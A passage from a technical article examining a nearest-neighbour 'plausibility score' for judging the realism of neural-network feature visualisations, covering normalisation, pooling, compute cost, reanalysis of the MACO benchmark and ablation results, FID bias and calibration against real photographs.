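In layer A, the visualisation is 3.8 times as far from its nearest photograph as a typical photograph is from its own nearest neighbour. In layer B, it is 6.0 times as far. Layer B contributed 9 per cent of the raw sum but now shows the larger deviation.

The division can reverse a ranking. Suppose a second visualisation lies at (12, 6) in layer A and (0, 2) in layer B. Its nearest distances are 4.00 and 1.97, so its raw sum is 5.97 and it looks much more plausible than the first visualisation, whose raw sum is 12.44. After the division, the second scores 1.4 + 10.4 = 11.8 and the first scores 3.8 + 6.0 = 9.8, so the first looks more plausible.

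Scaling every vector to unit length removes differences in length. In layer A, the first visualisation's vector is more than twice as long as photograph 3's but points only 8 degrees away from it, so the distance falls to 0.14. In layer B, the nearest photograph's vector is 76 degrees away, which gives a distance of 1.23, or 90 per cent of the sum. All three calculations fit the published description, and a reader who doesn't know which one a researcher used can't tell what a low score means.

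### Normalising each layer

*Learning Non-Linear Invariants for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila, 2024) describes a normalisation of this kind. The detector uses no class labels, and many of the experiments train it on images of a single class. This makes the setting closer to that of the plausibility score than a search across all of ImageNet would be.

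In each layer they average the distances to the two nearest training images:

$$\text{dist}_\ell(v) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{x \in N_2^{(\ell)}(v)} \lVert f_\ell(v) - f_\ell(x) \rVert_2$$

Here $N_2^{(\ell)}(v)$ contains the two nearest neighbours of $v$ in layer $\ell$. They then divide by the average of the same quantity over the $N$ training images and add up the layers:

$$S_{2\text{NN}}(v) = \sum_\ell K_\ell \, \frac{\text{dist}_\ell(v)}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{dist}_\ell(x_i)}$$

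When the denominator is computed, each training image is left out of its own search, because it would otherwise be its own nearest neighbour at distance zero. The plausibility score uses one neighbour, so including the image would make the denominator zero. With two neighbours, it would halve the average nearest distance.

Doorenbos and colleagues add the nearest-neighbour score to a second one, which checks whether an image breaks regularities that hold almost exactly across the training set. The factor $K_\ell$ is the number of such regularities in layer $\ell$, and multiplying by it serves only to bring the two scores to a similar size. Someone who uses the nearest-neighbour score alone should set $K_\ell = 1$, because the original values would give more weight to layers with more regularities, for no reason connected to realism.

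For the first visualisation in the example, with $K_\ell = 1$, the formula gives 4.0 in layer A and 5.2 in layer B. These values differ from 3.8 and 6.0 because of the second neighbour, but the conclusion is the same. A second neighbour is also useful if the reference set contains near-duplicates. Two almost identical photographs each have a nearest-neighbour distance close to zero, and a few such pairs can lower the denominator and inflate every score in that layer.

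Normalising is also a choice about how much each layer counts. It measures each layer in units of the spread within the class, so a layer where the class is tightly packed can dominate the score, as layer A did before. This is most likely near the output, where classifiers often pack a class most tightly. Reporting $d_\ell(v)$ separately for each layer, alongside the references' own mean, lets readers see how much each layer contributes to the result.

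### Averaging over positions or comparing them separately

Most layers of a convolutional network produce a map with $H$ rows, $W$ columns and $C$ channels, but the distance formula needs a vector. There are several ways to convert the map into one.

The most literal way to turn the map into a vector is to flatten it into $H \times W \times C$ numbers. The distance then compares each position in the visualisation with the same position in the photograph, so two photographs of the same dog can be far apart if the dog stands on the left in one and on the right in the other.

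Like Lee and colleagues, Doorenbos and colleagues instead average each channel over all positions, which leaves $C$ numbers. Galesso and colleagues keep the positions apart but don't tie them to a place in the frame. They treat the $C$ numbers at each position as a separate vector and compare it with a library of $N$ such vectors, taken from any position in any training image. For position $j$, the score is the average distance to the $k$ nearest entries,

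$$s_j = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{r \in N_k(t_j)} \lVert t_j - r \rVert_2$$

where $t_j$ is the vector at position $j$ and $N_k(t_j)$ contains its $k$ nearest entries in the library. They use $k = 3$ and tried other distance functions, but the ordinary Euclidean distance worked best.

A map with one channel and two positions shows how the three approaches differ. Let the only reference photograph have activations (4, 0), meaning that the feature is strong on the left and absent on the right, and use one neighbour throughout:

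| Visualisation | Flattened | Averaged over positions | Positions compared separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 4), feature on the right | 5.66 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| (2, 2), weak everywhere | 2.83 | 0 | 2 and 2 |

Flattening gives the mirrored visualisation a worse score than the smeared one, although a mirrored photograph is still realistic. Averaging can't distinguish either of them from the photograph. Only the separate comparison scores the mirrored image as plausible and the smeared one as implausible.

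Comparing each position separately can also miss errors. It suited Galesso and colleagues, who needed a map of local scores to find an unfamiliar object within a street scene, but a visualisation often goes wrong in its overall arrangement. An image with five beaks scattered across it could match real beaks at each position and get low scores everywhere. Averaging over positions would be more likely to detect the extra beaks, because the beak channel would be active over too much of the image. The separate comparison does capture some information about arrangement in later layers, where each position draws on a larger area of the image. Using both methods would cover more kinds of unrealism than using either alone.

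Applying the spatial variant to visualisations requires reducing the $H \times W$ local scores to one. Their mean describes the whole image, while their maximum describes only its least realistic position.

### Memory and computation

Memory use depends mainly on how many numbers represent each image. A ResNet-50 that receives images of 224 by 224 pixels has four main stages, whose outputs range from 56 × 56 positions with 256 channels to 7 × 7 positions with 2,048 channels. Averaging each channel over its positions gives 3,840 numbers per image across the four stages, while flattening the outputs gives about 1.5 million. At four bytes per number, 1,000 reference photographs of one class take up 15 megabytes if averaged and 6 gigabytes if flattened. A researcher can process the classes one at a time and discard the stored activations after each, so memory use needn't grow with the number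 of classes.

Passing the photographs through the network takes the most computation when the vectors are short. With 500 classes and 1,000 photographs per class, this means half a million passes. These are needed only once per network, because the stored activations can be reused for every visualisation method.

Calculating the distances takes little compute. Each visualisation requires one distance per reference image and layer, so $M$ visualisations with $N$ reference images per class and $|S|$ layers require $M \times N \times |S|$ distances. For 500 visualisations, 1,000 reference images per class and four layers, that is 2 million.

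Normalising adds many more comparisons, because each photograph has to be compared with every other photograph of its class. There are $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, or 499,500 per class and layer, and about a billion for 500 classes and four layers. A single graphics processor can still handle this with averaged features, and these comparisons too have to be made only once per network.

Comparing positions separately takes the most computation. A 14 × 14 map has 196 positions, so 1,000 photographs yield a library of 196,000 vectors. One visualisation needs 196 × 196,000, or about 38 million, distances in that layer alone, compared with 1,000 for averaged features. Galesso and colleagues reduce the computation by cutting their library to 100,000 vectors. They considered picking these at random or with a greedy procedure that keeps nearest-neighbour distances close to those from the full library. A library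 of that size would roughly halve the number of distances here, to about 20 million per visualisation. A smaller library can also lengthen the nearest distances, so every method in a comparison has to use the same one.

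## What did the study that introduced the score find?

Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the Fourier method and CBR on three ImageNet classifiers, and MACO came out best on every score they computed. Two of the classifiers are vision transformers: ViT, a standard one, and FlexiViT, which can work with patches of different sizes. The third, ResNetV2, is a convolutional network. Each score covers 500 visualisations. These are the plausibility scores, where lower is better:

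| | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 1,473 | 1,097 | 1,248 |
| Fourier | 1,815 | 1,817 | 1,837 |
| CBR | 1,866 | 1,920 | 1,933 |

MACO's score is 19 per cent lower than Fourier's on FlexiViT, 40 per cent on ViT and 32 per cent on ResNetV2. Fourier's score is only 3 to 5 per cent lower than CBR's. MACO therefore came closest to real photographs on this measure, but the study gives no score for real photographs, so we can't tell how close it came.

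### The two other scores

Fel and colleagues present plausibility as one of three new metrics for feature visualisation, alongside transferability and "alignment with natural images". For alignment they use the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced to judge networks that generate images. FID passes two sets of images through Inception-v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and takes 2,048 numbers per image from its last pooling layer. It then compares the means $\mu$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma$ of the two sets:

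$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_v \rVert_2^2 + \text{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_v - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_v)^{1/2}\Big)$$

Here $r$ stands for the real images, $v$ for the visualisations, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to $(\mu_r - \mu_v)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_v)^2$, where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Suppose the real images have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and every visualisation has the value 5. The means agree, but FID is 4 because the visualisations don't vary. Each visualisation could still lie very close to a real image and get an excellent plausibility score.

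Fel and colleagues took their real images from the ImageNet validation set. They cropped each 512-pixel visualisation to its central 299 by 299 pixels, so FID depends on only about a third of its area. They describe FID as a comparison with natural images of the same category, but 500 visualisations spread over hundreds of classes are far too few to estimate a covariance matrix for each class, so they presumably pooled the classes. A pooled FID would stay the same if all the "shark" visualisations looked like dogs and all the "dog" visualisations looked like sharks, but the plausibility score would get worse.

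The transferability score is simpler. It is the share of visualisations that another classifier $g$ assigns to the intended class $c_m$:

$$T_g = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\big[g(v_m) = c_m\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the prediction is right and 0 otherwise. Fel and colleagues used six classifiers: MobileNet, VGG16, Xception, EfficientNet, a small ConvNeXt and DenseNet. They report results for each classifier for MACO and Fourier, but not for CBR. The table below shows averages across the six.

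| | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID, MACO | 230.7 | 241.7 | 312.7 |
| FID, Fourier | 250.3 | 257.8 | 318.2 |
| FID, CBR | 247.1 | 268.6 | 346.4 |
| Transferability, MACO | 81% | 64% | 91% |
| Transferability, Fourier | 40% | 40% | 38% |

MACO leads in all 18 transferability comparisons. The gap ranges from 11 percentage points, for ViT images shown to MobileNet or Xception, to 70 points for ResNetV2 images shown to VGG16, which recognised 90 per cent of MACO's images and 20 per cent of Fourier's.

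### Where the scores disagree

On FlexiViT, Fourier has a better plausibility score than CBR (1,815 against 1,866) but a worse FID (250.3 against 247.1). Both gaps are small, so the two methods may be about equally good there.

FID and the plausibility score disagree more about the size of MACO's lead. MACO's FID is only 2 to 8 per cent lower than Fourier's, while its plausibility score is 19 to 40 per cent lower. FID is a squared distance, whereas the plausibility score uses ordinary distances. Taking the square root of FID to make the two more comparable shrinks MACO's FID lead to between 1 and 4 per cent.

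The network on which MACO helps most also depends on the score. Its lead over Fourier is largest on ViT by plausibility, on FlexiViT by FID and on ResNetV2 by transferability. The mismatch between scores is clearest on ResNetV2, where other classifiers recognise MACO's images far more often than Fourier's, yet the two methods have nearly the same FID.

One possible reason is that the plausibility score uses the layers of the same network that guided the optimisation. MACO may bring its images closer to photographs in those layers without bringing them much closer in Inception-v3. That can't be the whole explanation, because transferability is also measured with outside networks, and MACO has a large lead on it. But a high transferability score is weak evidence of realism, because a classifier can correctly label an unrealistic image. A picture filled with shark fins might even be easier to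 classify than an ordinary photograph of a shark.

### Could the differences be due to chance?

Fel and colleagues give no standard deviations, confidence intervals or repeated runs. Readers can estimate part of the uncertainty in the transferability results. If a classifier recognises a share $p$ of 500 images, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/500}$, which is at most 2.2 percentage points. The smallest gap, 11 points, is more than three times the standard error of a difference between two such shares, so the choice of classes is very unlikely to explain MACO's lead.

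A rougher argument suggests that MACO's plausibility lead of 342 points on FlexiViT is larger than two standard errors. The standard error of an average over 500 classes is the standard deviation divided by about 22. The lead would be smaller than two standard errors only if the difference between the two methods had a standard deviation of more than 3,800 from class to class, which is hard to believe when the average scores are below 2,000. Error bars of this kind still wouldn't account for the effect of settings. Fel and colleagues ran the baselines with a standard set of ten transformations and don't report tuning them for the newer networks.

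FID has a more serious problem with small samples, because its estimate is biased as well as noisy. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, show that the expected value from $N$ generated images is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{FID}_N] \approx \text{FID}_\infty + \frac{K}{N}$$

where $\text{FID}_\infty$ is the value with unlimited images. The constant $K$ depends on the generator, so giving every method the same number of images doesn't make the comparison fair. In one of their experiments, two generators with identical architectures changed places when the number of images changed.

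FID's inventors used 50,000 generated images, a hundred times as many as Fel and colleagues. By this formula, a bias of 1 point at 50,000 images becomes 100 points at 500. If the biases of two methods differed by a tenth of that, the comparison would shift by half of MACO's lead over Fourier on FlexiViT and almost twice its lead on ResNetV2. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has published $K$ for these methods. But there is good reason to expect a large bias, because 500 images can vary in at most 499 independent directions, so their covariance matrix contains no variation in the remaining directions of a 2,048-dimensional space.

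FID estimates can also be unreliable with samples much larger than 500. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) reports an estimate of about 8.1 from 10,000 CIFAR images, which was still falling towards zero as the sample grew. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that for Gaussian features the worst-case bias of the usual estimate grows as $d^2/n$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ the number of images. It also cites a constructed example with 2,048 features in which estimates from 50,000 images consistently rank two distributions in the wrong order.

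Chong and Forsyth correct the bias by calculating FID at several sample sizes and extrapolating to an infinite sample. This works when the terms beyond $K/N$ are small. Chen and colleagues find that the error left after this correction can grow with the cube of the number of features, so relying on the correction would be risky with four times as many features as images.

Even with enough images, FID has a mixed record as a measure of realism. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* found that FID rose steadily as photographs of faces received more noise, blur or black rectangles. Jayasumana (2024), in *Rethinking FID*, reports that FID conflicts with human ratings and doesn't capture levels of distortion. The FID results for MACO therefore add little to the plausibility results. They point in the same direction on all three networks, but a difference of 2 to 8 per cent from 500 images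 is too small to confirm anything, and the order of Fourier and CBR on FlexiViT could easily be due to chance.

### Taking MACO apart

Fel and colleagues also ran an ablation study, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes. They did this only on FlexiViT. The removals are cumulative, so the row "also without noise" has no transparency mask, no random crops and no added noise, and only the magnitude constraint is left. The mask is the transparency map that fades out the areas of little importance to the unit. Fel prints the same table in his thesis:

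| | Plausibility | FID | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO, complete | 571.7 | 211.0 | 5.12 |
| Without mask | 617.9 | 208.1 | 5.05 |
| Also without crops | 680.1 | 299.2 | 8.18 |
| Also without noise | 707.3 | 324.5 | 11.7 |
| Fourier | 673.3 | 259.0 | 3.22 |
| Fourier without transformations | 735.9 | 312.5 | 12.4 |

Removing the crops and the noise from MACO more than doubles the logit and makes the images less plausible. Removing Fourier's transformations also makes its images less plausible, and its logit becomes almost four times as high. This trade-off between activation and plausibility arises because, without random transformations, the optimiser can add fine detail that depends on exact pixel alignment, which raises the logit but takes the image further from real photographs. Fel and colleagues conclude that images close to natural ones do not necessarily maximise the logit.

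The trade-off between plausibility and logit holds within each method, but a better method can improve both. Even without its mask, MACO has a better plausibility score and a higher logit than Fourier. The table doesn't include the logits of real photographs, so it doesn't show whether an ordinary photograph of the class has a logit around 5 or around 12.

Ranking methods only by logit will therefore favour noisy images, while ranking them only by plausibility may favour images that barely activate the unit. Publishing the logit beside the plausibility score would let readers spot either problem.

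The random crops have by far the largest effect on FID, which rises by 91 points without them. Part of this rise may come from how Fel and colleagues measured FID. MACO optimises crops that cover about a quarter of the image on average, and FID uses a central window that covers about a third. Optimising crops may therefore produce patterns that look complete at roughly that scale. Plausibility also worsens by 62 points without the crops, so they probably bring a real improvement too.

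### How much comes from the magnitude constraint?

With every transformation removed from both methods, MACO's plausibility score is 707.3 and Fourier's is 735.9, so the magnitude constraint alone improves the score by about 29 points, or 4 per cent. FID is slightly worse with the constraint, at 324.5 against 312.5. Given the problems with FID, that isn't strong evidence that the constraint does harm, but it doesn't support the idea that a natural spectrum is enough to make an image look natural.

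The complete version of MACO leads Fourier by 101.6 points in this table. The constraint accounts for 28.6 of them and the mask for 46.2. The other 26.8 arise because MACO gains 89.4 points from crops and noise, while Fourier gains only 62.6 from its ten transformations. Fel and colleagues take this as a sign that Fourier benefits less from transformations than MACO does. But the two methods used different transformations, so MACO's crops may simply be better. Testing Fourier with MACO's crops and noise would settle this, but the table doesn't include that test. The split of the 101.6 points also depends on the order in which the parts were removed.

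The mask changes the plausibility score by 46.2 points, or 8 per cent, which is more than the effect of the noise and nearly half of MACO's lead over Fourier. This is surprising because Fel writes, without reporting a significance test, that the mask does not significantly affect any of the scores. His claim is reasonable for FID, which changes by 2.9 points, and for the logit, which changes by 0.07. The mask may help because it fades out repeated background patterns that have no counterpart in photographs.

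The table doesn't indicate that the Fourier images had a mask. When neither method uses a mask, MACO's lead falls to 55.4 points, or 8 per cent. The description of the main benchmark doesn't mention the mask, so it is unclear whether MACO had the same advantage there.

### Two scores for the same method

MACO's plausibility score on FlexiViT is 1,473 in the benchmark and 571.7 in the ablation study. Fourier's is 1,815 in the benchmark and 673.3 in the ablation study. These gaps between the two sets of results are larger than any difference between methods. The least plausible images in the ablation study score 735.9, half of MACO's score in the benchmark. Fel reprints both tables in his thesis without explaining the discrepancy.

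A change of units can't explain the difference between the benchmark and ablation scores, because the benchmark score is 2.58 times the ablation score for MACO and 2.70 times for Fourier. The two experiments may have used different layers, feature scaling or reference photographs. Of these, only the photographs could affect FID, and FID also changed, falling from 230.7 to 211.0 for MACO and rising from 250.3 to 259.0 for Fourier. If one experiment had just used fewer images, both values would probably have moved in the same direction. It seems more likely that the visualisations themselves were different. A difference in how the images were prepared for Inception-v3 could also explain the change, since *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) describes work showing that details such as the resizing function can change FID greatly.

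MACO's FID differs by 19.7 points between two tables about the same network, slightly more than its 19.6-point lead over Fourier in the benchmark.

Fourier's plausibility scores for the three networks lie within 22 points of each other, although the networks have different architectures and there is no reason to expect their activations to be of similar size. Raw distances would be unlikely to agree so closely. This suggests some kind of normalisation, even though unscaled features would otherwise seem the simplest explanation for scores in the thousands.

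A plausibility score can therefore be compared only with others from the same table. Someone who scores a new method on FlexiViT and gets 900 can't tell whether it beats MACO, because 900 is much better than one of MACO's published scores and much worse than the other. They would have to recompute MACO's score with their own settings. The ranking and the approximate size of MACO's lead are more stable. Its score is 19 per cent lower than Fourier's in the benchmark and 15 per cent lower in the ablation study.

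### What the comparison left out

The benchmark leaves out methods with learned priors because a trained generator would give them an unfair advantage. Fel and colleagues mention an older technique that would have an even more direct advantage. It penalises the distance between patches of the visualisation and the most similar patches in a collection of training images, so it minimises a kind of nearest-neighbour distance while making the image.

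Because of this exclusion, the score is useful mainly for comparing methods that use natural images to a similar degree. MACO takes its frequency magnitudes from natural images and the other two methods do not, but the ablation study suggests that this advantage is modest, at about 29 points.

Fel and colleagues warn, with good reason, against relying on a single score. The plausibility score doesn't measure variety, so a method could produce the same good image every time without lowering its score. FID measures variety but, if pooled across classes, doesn't measure whether an image shows the right class. Transferability does, but unrealistic images can still score well. None of the three measures whether a visualisation helps anyone understand the network, which Fel and colleagues tested separately in an experiment with human participants.

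## Which choices change the score, and how can it be calibrated?

A plausibility score depends on the layers, the number of neighbours, the reference photographs, the image size and the network used to compute the distances. Researchers can interpret a given distance by comparing it with the scores of real photographs under the same settings.

### Layers

Distances in early layers are sensitive to unnatural colours and fine grain because those layers represent colour and texture. Layers near the output mainly represent class identity, so a badly distorted image of a shark can still be close to images of real sharks there, as long as the network recognises it as a shark.

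Sensitivity also depends on which features the network has learned to use. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to separate malignant from benign skin lesions, using only photographs without ink marks or colour charts. They then tested 40 OOD detectors on photographs that did contain them, averaging results over 25 training runs. Most detectors found red ink more easily than green, purple or black ink, even though red is closer to the lesions' reddish brown.

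These are the AUROC values for k-NN distance, in per cent, from the supplement to *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*:

| | Red ink | Other ink | Charts in lesion-like colours | Other charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 82.2 | 70.3 | 91.5 | 91.0 |
| VGG16 | 83.7 | 62.1 | 81.3 | 74.2 |

Only 22 photographs had red ink alone, compared with 1,481 for purple and 839 for black, so the ink results would be weak evidence by themselves. An experiment with chest X-rays is more convincing. Anthony and colleagues added small squares to X-rays and measured how well Mahalanobis distance detected them. Hearts look bright in these images, and bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones. When the researchers darkened the heart in every training image and trained new networks, dark squares became easier to detect than bright ones.

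The effect also depends on the layer. The supplement gives results for Mahalanobis distance at every layer of a ResNet-18. Red ink was easier to detect in most layers but had no advantage in some, and a researcher who had tested only one of those would have missed the effect. The values in the table are from the layer and $k$ that worked best for each group of images, so two columns may use different layers. Someone scoring visualisations has no labelled examples for choosing the layer and $k$.

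Anthony and colleagues suggest that ink colour changes the features mostly along directions in which ordinary images vary a lot. Mahalanobis distance gives those directions little weight. A similar explanation may apply to plain k-NN distance, even though it doesn't reweight directions, because an image that moves along a direction in which the reference photographs vary widely can still end up near one of them.

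Two visualisations with equally unnatural colours could therefore get different scores. The difference may be smaller than it was for ink, because visualisations are usually unnatural over most of their area, and the detectors found colour charts of any colour almost perfectly once the charts covered more than a tenth of the image.

### Neighbours and reference photographs

Solving the k-NN density estimate for the distance shows how the score depends on the number of reference photographs $N$:

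$$r_k(z) \approx \left(\frac{k}{N \, c_d \, p(z)}\right)^{1/d}$$

With $k$ fixed, the distance shrinks as $N^{-1/d}$, where $d$ is the effective dimension, the number of directions in which the features of the class really vary. This can be far smaller than the length of the vector. Switching from ImageNet's 50 validation photographs per class to 1,300 training photographs multiplies the nearest distance by $26^{-1/d}$, which is a fall of 28 per cent if $d$ is 10 and 3 per cent if $d$ is 100.

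This applies to an image that lies among the photographs. A visualisation usually lies outside the region that photographs occupy, and more photographs can't close that gap. Let $h$ be its distance from that region, and let $r$ be the distance from the nearest point of the region to the nearest photograph. If the two are at right angles, the visualisation's distance to the nearest photograph is $\sqrt{h^2 + r^2}$. With $h = 3$, $r = 1$ and $d = 10$, using 26 times as many photographs reduces $r$ to 0.72, but reduces the visualisation's distance only from 3.16 to 3.09. The ratio of the visualisation's distance to a real photograph's therefore rises from 3.2 to 4.3, so dividing by the distances between real photographs doesn't make scores from different reference sets comparable.

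The same formula covers $k$. The tenth neighbour is about 26 per cent further away than the nearest one if $d$ is 10, and 2 per cent if $d$ is 100. The distance depends on $k$ through the share $k/N$, so a value of $k$ from one study can't simply be copied into another with a different $N$. For ImageNet, Sun and colleagues chose a $k$ of about 0.1 per cent of the training photographs. In a class with 1,300 photographs, the same share gives a $k$ of about 1.

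With $k = 1$, a single odd reference image can make a visualisation look plausible. If one of the "white shark" photographs is really a cartoon, a cartoonish visualisation may score well. A larger $k$ prevents this but penalises unusual views. A shark lying on a boat deck might have only three similar photographs in the reference set, so it would look implausible at $k = 10$. The supplement lists $k$ values of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 20 for k-NN distance but gives results only for the best combination of $k$ and layer, so it doesn't show how much $k$ matters. Reporting the score at two values, such as 1 and 5, would be an easy way to check this.

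Approximate search can also change the score, because it sometimes misses the true nearest neighbour and returns one further away. Sun and colleagues point out that it takes milliseconds even with billions of images, but it is unnecessary with about a thousand photographs per class.

### Nearly equal distances and hubs

In a space with many dimensions, the nearest photograph may be hardly any closer than an average one. A squared distance is a sum with one term per dimension. If the terms are independent, the sum grows in proportion to $d$ while its random variation grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$. For two random points from a standard Gaussian distribution, this gives

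$$\frac{\text{standard deviation of the distance}}{\text{average distance}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{2d}}$$

The ratio is 22 per cent with 10 dimensions and 1.6 per cent with 2,048. With 2,048 dimensions, the nearest of 1,000 points is only 4 or 5 per cent closer than a typical one. In *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?*, Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999) proved that the nearest and furthest distances converge under much broader conditions than independence, and observed the effect in data with as few as 10 to 15 dimensions.

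The effect is weaker for network features, whose effective dimension is smaller, but a percentage difference between two scores still means little on its own. A visualisation 5 per cent further away than real photographs of a class is clearly unusual if the photographs' own nearest distances are all within 2 per cent of each other, but not if they vary by 30 per cent. MACO's lead over Fourier could be small or very large relative to this variation.

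High-dimensional data also tends to contain hubs, which are points that are the nearest neighbour of a great many others. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) show in *Hubs in Space* that hubs become more common as the number of dimensions grows. A point near the centre of the data is slightly closer to the other points on average. When all distances are nearly equal, this difference is often enough to make it the nearest neighbour.

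If a few photographs, called hubs, are the nearest neighbours of most visualisations, the plausibility score mainly measures distance from the centre of the class. To check, a researcher can find the nearest reference photograph for each of several hundred images of the class and count how often each reference is matched. If 10 of the 1,300 references account for half of the matches, the score depends heavily on those 10.

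One possible remedy is the local outlier factor (LOF), which compares how crowded the area around an image is with the areas around its neighbours. Results in the supplement are mixed. With ViT-B/32, LOF was better than k-NN distance at detecting both red ink (91 per cent against 82) and other ink (77 against 70). On photographs of pills with ink marks, using a ResNet-18, k-NN distance was better for both groups of colours (93 against 84 and 86 against 62).

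### Image size and cropping

Shrinking a visualisation to fit the network's input can destroy its finest patterns. If the width goes from 512 pixels to 224, a ripple that repeated every 4 pixels would have to repeat every 1.75 pixels, but a pixel grid can't represent a ripple that repeats more often than every 2. If the resizing function smooths the image first, the ripple disappears. Otherwise it turns into a coarser pattern that wasn't in the original.

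Shrinking the image can remove the high-frequency noise that makes many visualisations look artificial. This would help the methods with the most noise, which are probably Fourier and CBR. Scoring a 224-pixel crop at full size keeps the noise but covers only 19 per cent of the image. The two approaches could rank methods differently, and Fel and colleagues don't say which one they used for the plausibility score.

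Standard preparation shrinks an ImageNet photograph and then takes a central crop. If photographs prepared this way were compared with full-size crops of visualisations, the distances would reflect differences in scale as well as realism. Scoring all the images once with shrinking and once without would show whether the ranking depends on this choice.

### The training run

Two networks with the same architecture, training data and accuracy can give very different nearest-neighbour distances. In *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023) trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 ten times, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and other random steps in training. Accuracy had a standard deviation of only about 0.3 percentage points. They used seven detectors to separate CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers.

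The AUROC for k-NN distance averaged 77 per cent, with a standard deviation of 15 points and a gap of 50 points between the best and worst runs. Depending on the seed, k-NN distance could rank anywhere from first to last among the seven detectors. The range was 23 points for Mahalanobis distance and only 3 for a score based on the highest softmax probability. Szyc and colleagues report in their supplement that when they set the threshold to accept 95 per cent of ordinary images, the k-NN detector rejected 19 per cent of the house numbers on average, with a range of 47 points.

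k-NN distance was more stable with a MobileNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10 images, where its AUROC varied by only 4 points between seeds. Drawing a different random sample of out-of-distribution images changed its AUROC by about 1 point, so the instability comes from the network rather than the choice of test images.

Training choices other than the seed also matter. Szyc and colleagues trained one ResNet on images with random colour changes and another on images with random rectangles blanked out. Their accuracies were similar, at 88 and 89 per cent, but the AUROC for k-NN distance was 88 per cent on the first and 61 per cent on the second.

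Szyc and colleagues suggest that training fixes the boundaries between classes much more firmly than the arrangement of images within a class. Classification depends only on the boundaries. With 5,000 training images per class in a space of about 2,000 dimensions, many arrangements give the same accuracy but can give different nearest-neighbour distances.

These experiments used small images and measured detection, so the effect may differ in size for visualisations of ImageNet classes. But the plausibility score relies on the same kind of distance, and it has an extra source of variation because a new training run changes both the visualisations and the features used to score them. MACO's lead over Fourier was about twice as large on ViT as on FlexiViT. With only one trained network of each kind, we can't tell whether the architecture causes that difference or whether a second ViT would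 have given a much smaller lead.

Someone explaining one particular network can treat its weights as given, but claiming that one method makes more plausible images than another on vision transformers in general requires testing several trained networks.

### The judging network

The judging network is the one whose layers supply the distances. Fel and colleagues used the same network that guided the optimisation, so a low score may partly reflect quirks specific to that network.

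To test how much the choice of scoring network matters, a researcher could make visualisations for several networks and score each set with every network. If MACO beats Fourier whichever network does the scoring, its advantage doesn't depend on one network's quirks. If it wins only when the same network is used for visualisation and scoring, the images have probably become closer to photographs only by that network's own measure. Görgün and colleagues did part of this when they evaluated VITAL with two feature extractors.

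A second training run of the same architecture is worth including, since it changes the weights and little else. At least one judging network should not be an ImageNet classifier, because an image that misleads one classifier often misleads others trained on the same photographs.

Scoring with an outside network also has a drawback, because a visualisation may show something that the original network detects and the outside network ignores. A realistic image could then score badly because the two networks differ.

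### Calibrating against real photographs

Calibration places a visualisation's distance between two others: the distance for real photographs of the same class and the distance for real photographs of other classes. For each class and layer, it works as follows:

1. Set aside some photographs of the class and use the rest as the reference set.
2. Score each held-out photograph against the reference set as if it were a visualisation, and call the median distance $S_\ell$.
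3. Score photographs of other classes against the same reference set, and call the median distance $D_\ell$.
4. Score the visualisation $v$ and compute its position between the two.

$$C_\ell(v) = \frac{d_\ell(v) - S_\ell}{D_\ell - S_\ell}$$

A value of 0 means the visualisation is as close to the references as a typical photograph of the class, and a value of 1 means it is as far away as a typical photograph of something else. Suppose $S_\ell$ is 0.60 and $D_\ell$ is 0.90. A MACO image at a distance of 0.84 then has a calibrated score of 0.8, and a Fourier image at 0.96 has a score of 1.2. The raw distances differ by 13 per cent, but only the MACO image is closer to photographs of the class than a typical photograph of another class is.

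The held-out photographs should be ones the network wasn't trained on. Training pulls the features of the training images towards their class, so baseline distances measured from those images would be too small. ImageNet's 50 validation photographs per class are suitable, with training photographs as the references. All of these photographs need the same resizing and cropping as the visualisation.

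The result also depends on which other classes supply the second baseline. Hammerheads are closer to white sharks than teapots are, so it is better to report related and unrelated classes separately. The photographs need checking too, because one labelled "scuba diver" may also contain a shark. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) found in *In or Out?* that more than half of the images in some datasets used to test out-of-distribution detectors for ImageNet contained an object from one of ImageNet's own classes.

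In early layers, $C_\ell$ can become unstable. These layers carry little information about class, so photographs of sharks and dolphins may be almost equally far from the references. The denominator is then close to zero, and a tiny change in distance produces a huge change in the score. A percentile avoids the problem:

$$q_\ell(v) = \frac{1 + \text{number of held-out photographs at least as far away as } v}{1 + n}$$

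Here $n$ is the number of held-out photographs of the class. If 2 of 50 are at least as far from the references as the visualisation, $q_\ell$ is 3/51, or about 6 per cent. The lowest possible value with 50 photographs is about 2 per cent, so the percentile can't rank visualisations that are farther from the references than all 50. Reporting both numbers for each layer covers these visualisations as well as closer ones.

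Both baselines come from real photographs, but a visualisation can be far from both in feature space, in a direction where there are no photographs. A calibrated score of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that the image is a mixture of shark and non-shark. A score below 0 also needs checking, because the image may be near the centre of the class in feature space, and so closer to the references than most real photographs are.

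### Intervals over classes and seeds

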